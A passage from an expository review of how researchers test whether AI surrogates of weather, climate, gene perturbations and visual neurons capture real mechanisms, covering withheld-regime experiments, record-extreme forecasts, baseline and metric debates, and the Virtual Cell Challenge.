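Both emulators' responses also faded too slowly. The hidden variables carry information between time steps, which an emulator given only the current value of the slow variable lacks. Averaging the data over ten time steps removed most of this hidden memory, and the emulator with state-dependent noise then matched both the usual distribution of values and the response of the variance quite closely. More data would not have helped, since the original training run was already practically infinite. The method works only for the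 slow variable, as neither fast variable can be modelled successfully on its own.

Climate emulators also leave out variables. According to *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026), three versions of ACE2 include land surface temperature but not soil moisture or snow. They reproduce temperature extremes but lose the land's ability to carry the effects of past weather forward. Dry soil in spring can make a summer hotter, but an experimenter can't test this by changing soil moisture in these emulators.

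Falasca builds small emulators for particular questions, to allow a careful choice of variables. One has 20 variables for patterns of ocean temperature and one for global radiation, and was trained on a 600-year simulation with constant carbon dioxide. Falasca gave it the ocean temperatures from a simulation in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. With the direct effect of the gas subtracted, which the emulator doesn't represent, the trend in radiation was −0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in the simulation. The emulator's sensitivity map has the same contrast between the eastern and western Pacific as those of physics-based models. Falasca considers variance responses the most revealing test, but the emulator has not yet passed it. Its variance responses changed each time Falasca retrained the noise, so the paper leaves them out.

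### Judging a response that nobody has observed

Nobody knows the true sensitivity map of the atmosphere, and Van Loon and colleagues point out that there is no reason in advance to trust the physics-based models over ACE2-ERA5. The comparison is most useful where the physics-based models agree and physicists can explain why. If an emulator's land cools when the ocean warms, that is strong evidence of a fault, and so is a response with the wrong sign over the low clouds of the eastern Pacific. If an emulator differs only in the strength of a response, and the physics-based models disagree about that strength too, we can learn very little from the difference.

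Physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, provide another standard. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can meet this standard and still be far from the truth, because each law rules out only some wrong models. For example, a simulated pendulum with the wrong strength of gravity can conserve energy perfectly and still swing at the wrong speed.

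Another test is to find relationships in the real record and check whether an emulator preserves them. Lassen and colleagues did this for winds high above the Arctic. They took 772 winter dates on which the circulation was close to average and looked for earlier conditions that predicted how it would change. Pangu-Weather and two other AI models departed from these relationships in ways that their forecast errors had not revealed. Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, likewise found that the model with the smallest forecast error is not always the one whose behaviour over time is most realistic. These tests use the real atmosphere as the standard, but they involve no intervention, so an emulator could pass them by reproducing correlations alone.

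Falasca suggests estimating the real atmosphere's responses from its natural fluctuations, using the fluctuation-dissipation theorem from physics. In the simplest case, if an unusually warm patch of sea typically loses half its extra warmth in a month, an artificially warmed patch should do the same. Researchers could then compare an emulator's response to a small push with an estimate based only on observations.

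The theorem requires the current values of the chosen variables to contain all the past information relevant to their future. If a cause is missing, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, an estimate based only on barometer readings and storms would predict that pushing down the needle brings on a storm. Including air pressure would remove this error, but nobody has a complete list of the variables needed for the real atmosphere.

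## Withholding a range of conditions and testing on it

When nobody can intervene on the target, researchers can instead remove every example of some kind of event from the surrogate's training data, retrain the surrogate, and test it on events of that kind. An ordinary held-out test usually leaves examples similar to the test cases in the training data. In the rectangle example, a random split would set aside a few rectangles of every size, while withholding a range would mean training on rectangles with sides up to 10 and testing on rectangles with sides of 20.

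The design also differs from an imposed change, such as warming a patch of ocean. The test events happened, so predictions can be checked against the historical record, but nobody changed one cause while holding the others fixed.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied this design to FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts global weather six hours ahead. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. The group removed strong tropical cyclones from the ERA5 record of 1979 to 2015 and retrained the networks without them. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest class.

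A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. The group removed every snapshot of the world's weather in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above. These snapshots made up a quarter of the data. As a control, the group removed a random quarter of the snapshots, matched by season, from another copy but kept all the strong storms. Two more training sets each lacked strong storms in only one ocean. The group trained five networks on each set from different random starting points, since networks that score equally on a held-out test can differ on unfamiliar inputs.

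| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms strengthen, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Western Pacific storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

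When the model was trained on the full data or the random control, the pressure in almost all of the 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 fell below 970 hPa, the group's threshold for Category 5, about a day late. When it was trained without strong storms, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted its strengthening with some success for a day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. If the storm was already below 988 hPa at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast the storms' paths about as well as networks trained on the full data, and did equally well on global weather and weaker storms, so the failure did not show up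 in the usual scores.

The random control shows that a smaller training set does not explain the result. A lack of low pressures does not explain it either, because the training data still included winter storms outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. But these storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

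The removal may exaggerate the failure, though, because it selects storms by what they did next. Part of the training uses the weather 6 and 12 hours after each snapshot, so the group also had to drop the snapshots just before a storm crossed 988 hPa. Suppose half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen to 985 within 12 hours and the other half weaken to 995. After the removal, only the storms that weaken remain, and a network that fits them perfectly will predict that every storm at 990 hPa weakens. Unaltered data has a similar effect, since no storm in it goes on to exceed the record intensity, but few storms come close enough to the record for this to matter much.

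### Strong storms in another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms in only one ocean did much better in that ocean than the networks trained without them anywhere. They predicted that every tested storm would strengthen, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. FourCastNet had apparently learned a pattern that applies to strong tropical cyclones in either ocean, but not how to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

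A pattern that transfers between oceans may still fall short of the mechanism. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Take a wind of 50 metres per second at 100 kilometres from the centre, with f = 0.00005 per second. The right-hand side is 0.025 + 0.0025 = 0.0275, so Z must rise by about 2.8 metres per kilometre.

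The storms in ERA5 satisfy this basic physical relation between wind and pressure. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, and training on strong storms made no clear difference. The networks trained on the full data forecast the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well, but they did so without reproducing the relation.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

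An event can also be missing from the training data because nothing like it had yet happened in that place. On 16 April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The most for that area in the training data of three AI models was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm.

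The group considers two explanations for the successes. A model could have learned to predict the heavy rain from weaker events in the same place ("extrapolation") or from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong ("translocation"). Translocation was possible here because similar storms in the northern hemisphere had produced up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The group therefore calls the Dubai storm a regional gray swan rather than a global one, which would exceed every similar event anywhere in the training data.

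Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have cost too much, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten years of altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. The model's forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, but it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that GraphCast had succeeded by translocation, meaning that it applied to Dubai what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

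However, capping the rain leaves the storms in the data, so some storms with enough moisture for 60 mm of rain drop only 30 mm. Even a network that had learned the correct relation between moisture and rain would have to unlearn it to fit these storms, and its forecast for Dubai would drop too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GraphCast applies the same relation in different places, but weaker evidence of how it learned that relation. Removing the heaviest storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a better test. The group accepts that some extrapolation remains possible.

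GraphCast's training data contained heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere, but for five storms that dropped roughly 90 to 100 mm, it predicted between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead. This is partly because neural networks tend to smooth out small-scale features such as intense rain. In FuXi's forecasts for Dubai, for example, the peak was about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare in both cases, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

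### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi across many events with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. For each point on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the heat, cold and wind records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and found every case in 2020 that broke one. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

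Across all weather conditions, the three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather also forecast temperature more accurately. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the same was true in 2018. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, with errors that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if they had a soft cap near the local record.

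Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42. The ideal forecast is 39. If the temperature reaches 40, it beats the record by 1 degree and the forecast is 1 degree too low. If it reaches 42, both differences are 3 degrees. We should therefore expect even a perfect forecaster of averages to make larger errors when records are broken by larger margins. HRES is a single simulated run, so it isn't pulled towards the average in this way.

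A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2). In 2022, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. The gap was smaller when the records were measured at weather stations, with 62–63% for ECMWF and 50–52% for the AI models.

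In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles. In two-day forecasts, their scores for temperatures beyond the record were better than ECMWF's by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Results for wind were mixed. However, about 99% of the improvement for heat by FGN, one of the four, came from cases where no record was broken and FGN had given a lower probability of one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

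The studies conflict over the older models. Zhang and colleagues had mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison with two-day forecasts, scoring all the models against the same dataset each time, either ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis. For heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 but larger errors against ECMWF's analysis. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better against both. The evidence that physics-based forecasts are better on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

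### Cyclone forecasts by newer models

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. For 2025, they could score the predicted positions of 41 storms. FGN gave the true position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of them, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but they underestimated the strength of those winds, and their ensembles did not represent the uncertainty correctly.

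Lower pressure accompanied stronger wind almost as consistently in the forecasts as in ECMWF's analysis. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for the analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not show the models have learned a physical mechanism.

These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. The networks trained without strong storms also predicted tracks well, and even those trained on the full data made storms too weak. The newer models learned from data that included strong cyclones, so their success doesn't show that they could have succeeded without those examples. The results conflict more with TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, in which a physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on cyclone tracks, though TCBench covered different models and seasons.

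Zhang and colleagues expected that AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. The heat results count against this, but an ensemble can outperform ECMWF's and still extrapolate poorly. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest retraining models without extreme events to find out how much their forecasts depend on similar events in training.

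### Other explanations for failure and success

A model can fail on extremes for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as its training objective. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compares forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead and finds that AI models generally catch fewer heat extremes than ECMWF's physics-based system. Much of the gap comes from smoothing, which developers can reduce by changing how they build and train the models.

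*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* suggests that coarse resolution, another possible cause of the weak cyclone winds in earlier AI models, matters less than one might think. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on historical cyclone records as well as global weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models, even though its inputs were far coarser than those of regional models. The weak winds in earlier models may therefore come partly from their training data, ERA5, which underestimates peak cyclone winds. Climate emulators also reproduce errors in their training data. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, emulators trained on the physics-based model SHiELD have the same excess of hot days as SHiELD itself.

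Success is also ambiguous, because a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another. A model could predict it by translocation, applying what it learned from other regions, as GraphCast seems to have done for Dubai. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that only events at or beyond the extreme end of the global training data can be evidence of extrapolation.

Even a clear failure on such an event wouldn't show which part of the mechanism the model got wrong. A record heatwave may combine still air, clear skies and dry soil, and the historical record doesn't show what would have happened with wetter soil. Hakim and Masanam isolated one cause by removing the humidity from a growing simulated hurricane, but they had no observed storm to compare it with.

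A simulator can provide test data that the historical record lacks. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an emulator on 100 simulated years and checked it against 50,000 simulated summers. Its frequency estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, which its training data should have included, so a failure to extrapolate can't be the whole explanation. Its short-term forecasts were still accurate enough to identify simulator runs heading towards extreme heat. By duplicating those runs and stopping others, the group accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with only 400 runs at a time.

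Researchers can also use a simulator to combine a withheld regime with an imposed change. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response of Ocean Climate Emulators* (2026) describes an ocean emulator tested on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, which was absent from its training data. The change was mainly in the pattern of conditions at the ocean's surface, and few values fell far outside the training range. The emulator reproduced large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but struggled with interactions in the ocean's interior. Versions from later in training had a lower mean squared error but did not always reproduce the ancient climate better.

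## Laboratory experiments on genes and neurons

Biologists can switch off a gene in a living cell or show a mouse any picture they choose, so they can check a surrogate's predictions by intervening on the target itself. But they can't test every combination. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and switching off the same pair may have different effects in different types of cell. Researchers therefore want surrogates that can predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

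### Gene perturbation screens

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA copied from a gene is called the gene's expression. Researchers can lower a chosen gene's expression with CRISPR interference or raise it with CRISPR activation. In a Perturb-seq screen, they perturb different genes in different cells of a large pool, then measure the expression of every gene in each cell. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024) tested GEARS, an early neural network for predicting the results of such screens. They used two screens, of 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, each with more than 170,000 measured cells.

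Some cells in a screen serve as controls. They go through the same procedure, but the molecule that guides the CRISPR tool to its target doesn't match any gene. The surrogate has to predict how gene expression differs between the perturbed cells and the controls. Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so researchers can only compare group averages, as in a trial on patients.

### Adding up two perturbations

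If we know what happens when gene A is perturbed and when gene B is perturbed, the simplest guess about perturbing both is to add the two effects. For each measured gene, this gives

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is the gene's expression in control cells, y_A and y_B are its expression after each single perturbation, and ŷ_AB is the prediction for both. Expression is on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a gene's expression, measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale, is 3 in control cells, 5 when A is switched on and 4 when B is switched on. The additive prediction for switching on both is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. A multiplies the amount of RNA by four and B doubles it, so the two together should multiply it by eight. The table shows three mechanisms that could produce these same results for single perturbations.

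| How A and B affect the measured gene | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Through a shared switch, where only the stronger effect counts | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Each makes the other more effective | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Only the last column distinguishes the mechanisms. Correctly predicting 6 in the first row is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured the mechanism, because adding the two single results also gives 6. To predict 5 or 7 correctly, a surrogate must capture something about how A and B work together. Geneticists call a departure from this sum a genetic interaction. It is "buffering" if the combined effect is smaller than the sum, as in the second row, and "synergistic" if it is larger, as in the third.

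### Seven neural networks and two simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with baselines as simple as this one. Five of the networks (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, trained on expression measurements from millions of cells before being adapted to particular tasks. The other two were CPA and GEARS, which also uses a database of gene functions. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of perturbations, so the group added a linear step that converts their internal values into expression.

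The data came from a screen by other researchers, who had used CRISPR activation on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. The group trained the networks on all 100 single perturbations and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs. The two baselines were the additive prediction and "no change", which always predicted the expression of the control cells. Neither used data on pairs.

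Error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed expression, over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Every network had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. Scoring predictions by correlation, or using only the genes that changed most, gave the same result.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, so the group tested separately how well the networks found them. Across the 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, they identified 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000. They counted a network as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and they tried every threshold. No network found interactions better than the "no change" baseline did.

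"No change" can find interactions because its predictions differ from the additive ones. In the example above, it predicts 3, which is 3 below the additive prediction of 6, so it counts as predicting a strong buffering interaction. In general, it predicts the strongest interactions where the additive effect is largest. Most real interactions were buffering (2.3% of all measurements, against 0.6% synergistic), so this is a reasonable guess, although it uses no knowledge of the particular genes. The networks rarely predicted synergy and even more rarely predicted it correctly.

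The networks seem to have produced similar predictions. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real results. The same two haemoglobin genes were among the strongest predicted interactions for many pairs of perturbations. Most of the networks predicted almost no change in these two genes, even though the single perturbations affected them strongly.

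Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes simple misuse a less likely explanation. The CPA developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the group kept the original code. Earlier comparisons had used baselines that were easier to beat. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any gene whose perturbation was not in its training data.

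### Genes that nobody perturbed in the training data

A harder task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in the training data. Adding up known effects is impossible here, so the group used two other baselines. One predicted the average expression across all the training perturbations, whatever the gene. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y is the table of expression values and b is the average for each measured gene. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, each row of P describes a perturbation with ten numbers, and W is a 10 by 10 table, fitted to the data, that determines how the two descriptions combine. To predict a new perturbation, one only needs ten numbers that describe it.

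On three CRISPR interference screens, none of the tested networks consistently beat either baseline. The group then used the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned as G in the linear model. This version beat the average, but it didn't consistently beat the linear model that had learned its descriptions from the screen alone.

When the group took the descriptions of perturbations from a screen in a different cell line, the linear model improved in every case and outperformed everything else. A single screen of interventions in another kind of cell was therefore more useful than expression data from millions of unperturbed cells. The causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this. Similarly, the epidemic surrogates predicted lockdowns much better after training on runs with lockdowns.

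The study used only four datasets, all from cell lines that the group describes as cancerous, and did not remove perturbations that failed to change their target gene. When a perturbation fails, there is no intervention, so a surrogate that correctly predicted the effect of a successful one would be marked wrong.

### How predicting the average can score well

Several groups replied that the problem lay largely in the scoring. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company Shift Bioscience, identified two ways a prediction of the average can score well without containing any information about the perturbation.

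The first arises because perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that depend little on which gene was perturbed. A common score, called Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from the control. Suppose that in a screen of four genes, the average perturbation changes their expression by (2, 1, −1, −2), and one particular perturbation adds its own effect of (1, −1, −1, 1), so the observed change is (3, 0, −2, −1). A surrogate that always predicts the average change gets a correlation of 0.85, although its prediction includes none of the effect specific to this perturbation.

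Mejia and colleagues therefore measure changes from the average of all perturbed cells. The surrogate in the example now predicts (0, 0, 0, 0), while the right answer is (1, −1, −1, 1). If the shared change is a real response to losing a gene, such as slower growth, a surrogate no longer gets credit for predicting it, which is a drawback of this correction. But if the shared change comes from the procedure, it does not act through the perturbed gene, and a test of the gene's effect ought to exclude it.

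The second problem is that most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes. Suppose 25 genes out of 8,192 change by 1 and the rest stay the same. A surrogate that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 25/8,192, or about 0.003. A surrogate that predicts all 25 changes but is off by 0.1 on every gene has an error of 0.01, more than three times as large.

To show that this happens in practice, the group split the cells that had received each perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other. This "technical duplicate" is about as good as any prediction could be, since it comes from the same experiment. But in one large screen, with 32 cells in each half, the duplicate had a higher mean squared error than the average of all perturbations, because an average over so few cells is noisy.

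Their remedy is to weight each gene by how strongly it distinguishes the perturbation from the others:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i (μ_i − μ̂_i)²,

where μ_i is the observed average expression of gene i, μ̂_i the prediction and w_i the weight. They also define a weighted version of R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and never above 0 for the average.

GEARS did much better when the group trained it to minimise the weighted error. Its median weighted R² on pairs of genes rose from −0.068 with ordinary squared error to 0.555, close to the technical duplicate's score. The improvement was smaller on genes never perturbed in training, where GEARS beat the average only for the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes.

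These results show that an unsuitable score can spoil a model's training as well as its evaluation. However, the comparison on pairs did not include the additive baseline, so it does not refute the main finding of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) included that baseline in a larger study of 14 datasets and 13 scores. On the scores that best separated good predictions from uninformative ones, deep learning models outperformed the average, the control and the linear model, but beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

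### Choosing a score

Weighted scores have a different weakness, which is that they can hide errors on unaffected genes. If nearly all the weight is on the 25 genes that changed, a surrogate that gets them right can also wrongly predict that 500 unaffected genes will each change by 1, with little effect on its score. Its ordinary mean squared error would be about twenty times worse than that of a surrogate that predicted no specific effect. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) raise a related objection, that scores using only the most affected genes include no negative examples. They list a drawback for every score they consider. For instance, measuring changes from the average perturbation makes it unclear what a good baseline would be.

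*AmbiModBench* (2026) offers a way to test a score before relying on it. For 490 perturbations, it used part of the data as a nearly ideal prediction and mixed it in varying proportions with the average of all perturbations. It then scored each mixture on the rest of the data to measure how much the score improved as the share of the specific response increased. It also shuffled the prediction so that the right changes were assigned to the wrong genes. Some scores can't detect this shuffling because they compare only the overall spread of the values and ignore which gene each value belongs to.

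The choice of score matters for drugs too. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that it reverses the ranking of models. Other researchers think that asking whether deep learning beats simple baselines is the wrong question. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) examines nine datasets one perturbation at a time and finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the cases. Averaging these with the others hides any advantage a model has where the baselines fail. A test of mechanism should concentrate on the remaining cases, much as it should on pairs of genes whose combined effects are not additive.

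As of October 2026, researchers still had not agreed on which type of model is best, according to *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026). The evidence seems to show that some deep learning models learn about specific perturbations, although the early scores hid this. But beating the average is a low standard, and few models have reliably beaten the additive rule.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

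The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition to predict the results of new perturbation experiments. The organisers keep the results secret until the entries are in, so entrants can't fit their models to those results.

For the first Virtual Cell Challenge, Arc Institute perturbed 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and released some of the results for training. Three scores measured the average error across all genes, how well a team identified the genes that changed, and whether each prediction was closer to the result of its own perturbation than to the results of others (the perturbation discrimination score). Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines across all three scores.

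Teams found that they could raise the discrimination score by multiplying their predictions by a large number. The score measured distance by adding up the absolute differences across genes. If x_g is the predicted change in gene g, t_g the true change and c a large multiplier, the distance is

Σ_g |c x_g − t_g| = c Σ_g |x_g| − Σ_g sign(x_g) t_g.

The first term is the same for every perturbation compared with the prediction, so only the second term affects which perturbation is closest. The second term depends on whether each predicted change is up or down, but not on its size. Inflating the predictions made the average error much worse, but the organisers did not penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline on that score. gmdbioinformatics reports in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

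The organisers changed both the scoring and the task for the second competition. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), they perturbed genes in six cell lines, three for a public leaderboard and three for the final test. They gave teams only the gene expression of the control cells and a list of the perturbed genes, but teams could train on any other data. A combination of six scores determined the ranking.

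Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, announced that it had won the Arc virtual cell competition with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments. An account in Chinese, DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), gives the winning score as 0.4399. Two independent researchers with no laboratory or foundation model came second, with 0.3348. They combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies and put much of their effort into making the data comparable.

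The top five teams all started from the results of experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted them for the new cell line. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's predictions with earlier experimental results. The teams could do this because researchers had already perturbed nearly all the test genes in other cells. Public data on K562 cells covered 277 of the 300 test genes.

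The method resembles "translocation" in weather forecasting, where a model applies to Dubai what it has learned from similar storms elsewhere. It works to the extent that cells respond alike, which limited the models in the competition. In the organisers' analysis of the top ten models, summarised by DeepTech深科技, the predicted responses to perturbing one gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The models had learned what the cell lines had in common but much less about how they differed. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, remarked that the models did not yet add much to what a measurement from another cell line provides.

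Most models also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation on the leaderboard significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. A model could therefore win without accurately predicting which genes a perturbation does not change.

Teams had to predict results for single cells as well as averages, so the problem of individual effects arises here too. If a perturbation lowers the average expression of 20 genes, every cell may have changed slightly, or a few cells may have changed a lot. A surrogate that predicts only the average can't distinguish these cases.

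### CellGemma

A more recent model beats the average more clearly. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Google DeepMind and its partners trained on more than 564 million cells, then fine-tuned on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs, immune signals and changes to genes. Before training, they subtracted the average response from the data, so that CellGemma had to learn how each response differed from it.

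The researchers tested CellGemma in 32 settings, withholding drugs, genes, cell types or combinations of these. Because repeated experiments never agree perfectly, they expressed each result as a share of the best score that the noise in the data allows. CellGemma achieved 49%, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best published model that covers a similar range of perturbations. This is strong evidence that CellGemma has learned something specific about perturbations, though it still misses about half of the achievable signal. The main comparison includes pairs of genes but not the additive baseline.

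The team also used CellGemma to choose new experiments. They wanted to increase the amount of the protein GPNMB on thyroid cancer cells, because immune cells engineered to attack GPNMB miss cancer cells that have little of it. They virtually screened 15,000 compounds and genome-wide gene knockdowns, then tested some candidates in the laboratory. None of the tested perturbations had appeared in the training or evaluation data. Some compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

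Such a test is valuable because it checks predictions that someone intends to act on. But it provides limited evidence about mechanism, because a search for compounds that raise the level of one protein reveals little about the other genes those compounds affect. The number of successes also needs a baseline, such as the number of successes among compounds recommended by a simpler method.

### Designing an image for a neuron

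Neuroscientists choose interventions differently, by using the surrogate to design the experiment that tests it. They show an animal thousands of images and record the responses of neurons in its visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. They then train a neural network to predict each neuron's response to any image. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* (2024) calls such models "digital twins" of the visual cortex.

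To design an image for neuron i, the researchers start with random noise x and repeatedly change the pixels in whatever direction raises the predicted response f_i(x):

x ← x + η ∂f_i/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. They also limit the contrast, because otherwise the prediction could rise simply because the image became more intense. Finally, they show the finished image to the same animal and record from the same neuron. This is called a closed loop because the surrogate's predictions determine the next experiment.

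A designed image is a harder test than a held-out photograph. If the surrogate greatly overestimates the neuron's response to some strange pattern, the search is likely to find that pattern, and the real neuron will then respond weakly. But the test can miss underestimates. If the surrogate underestimates the response to an image that would drive the neuron even harder, the search will pass over that image and the animal will never see it.

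Two groups introduced the method in 2019. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, applied it to the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe neurons there as responding best to a small patch of stripes at a particular angle. Many of the designed images contained corners, checkerboards and other more complex patterns, and these drove the neurons more strongly than the striped patches did. The experiment therefore supported the surrogate's predictions over the standard account of these neurons.

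Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, recorded from V4, a later visual area, in monkeys. Some of their images raised activity at a recording site above the level that natural images produced. They designed other images for the harder goal of activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. They achieved this only partly, but it is the more informative test, because a generally striking image might excite every site at once.

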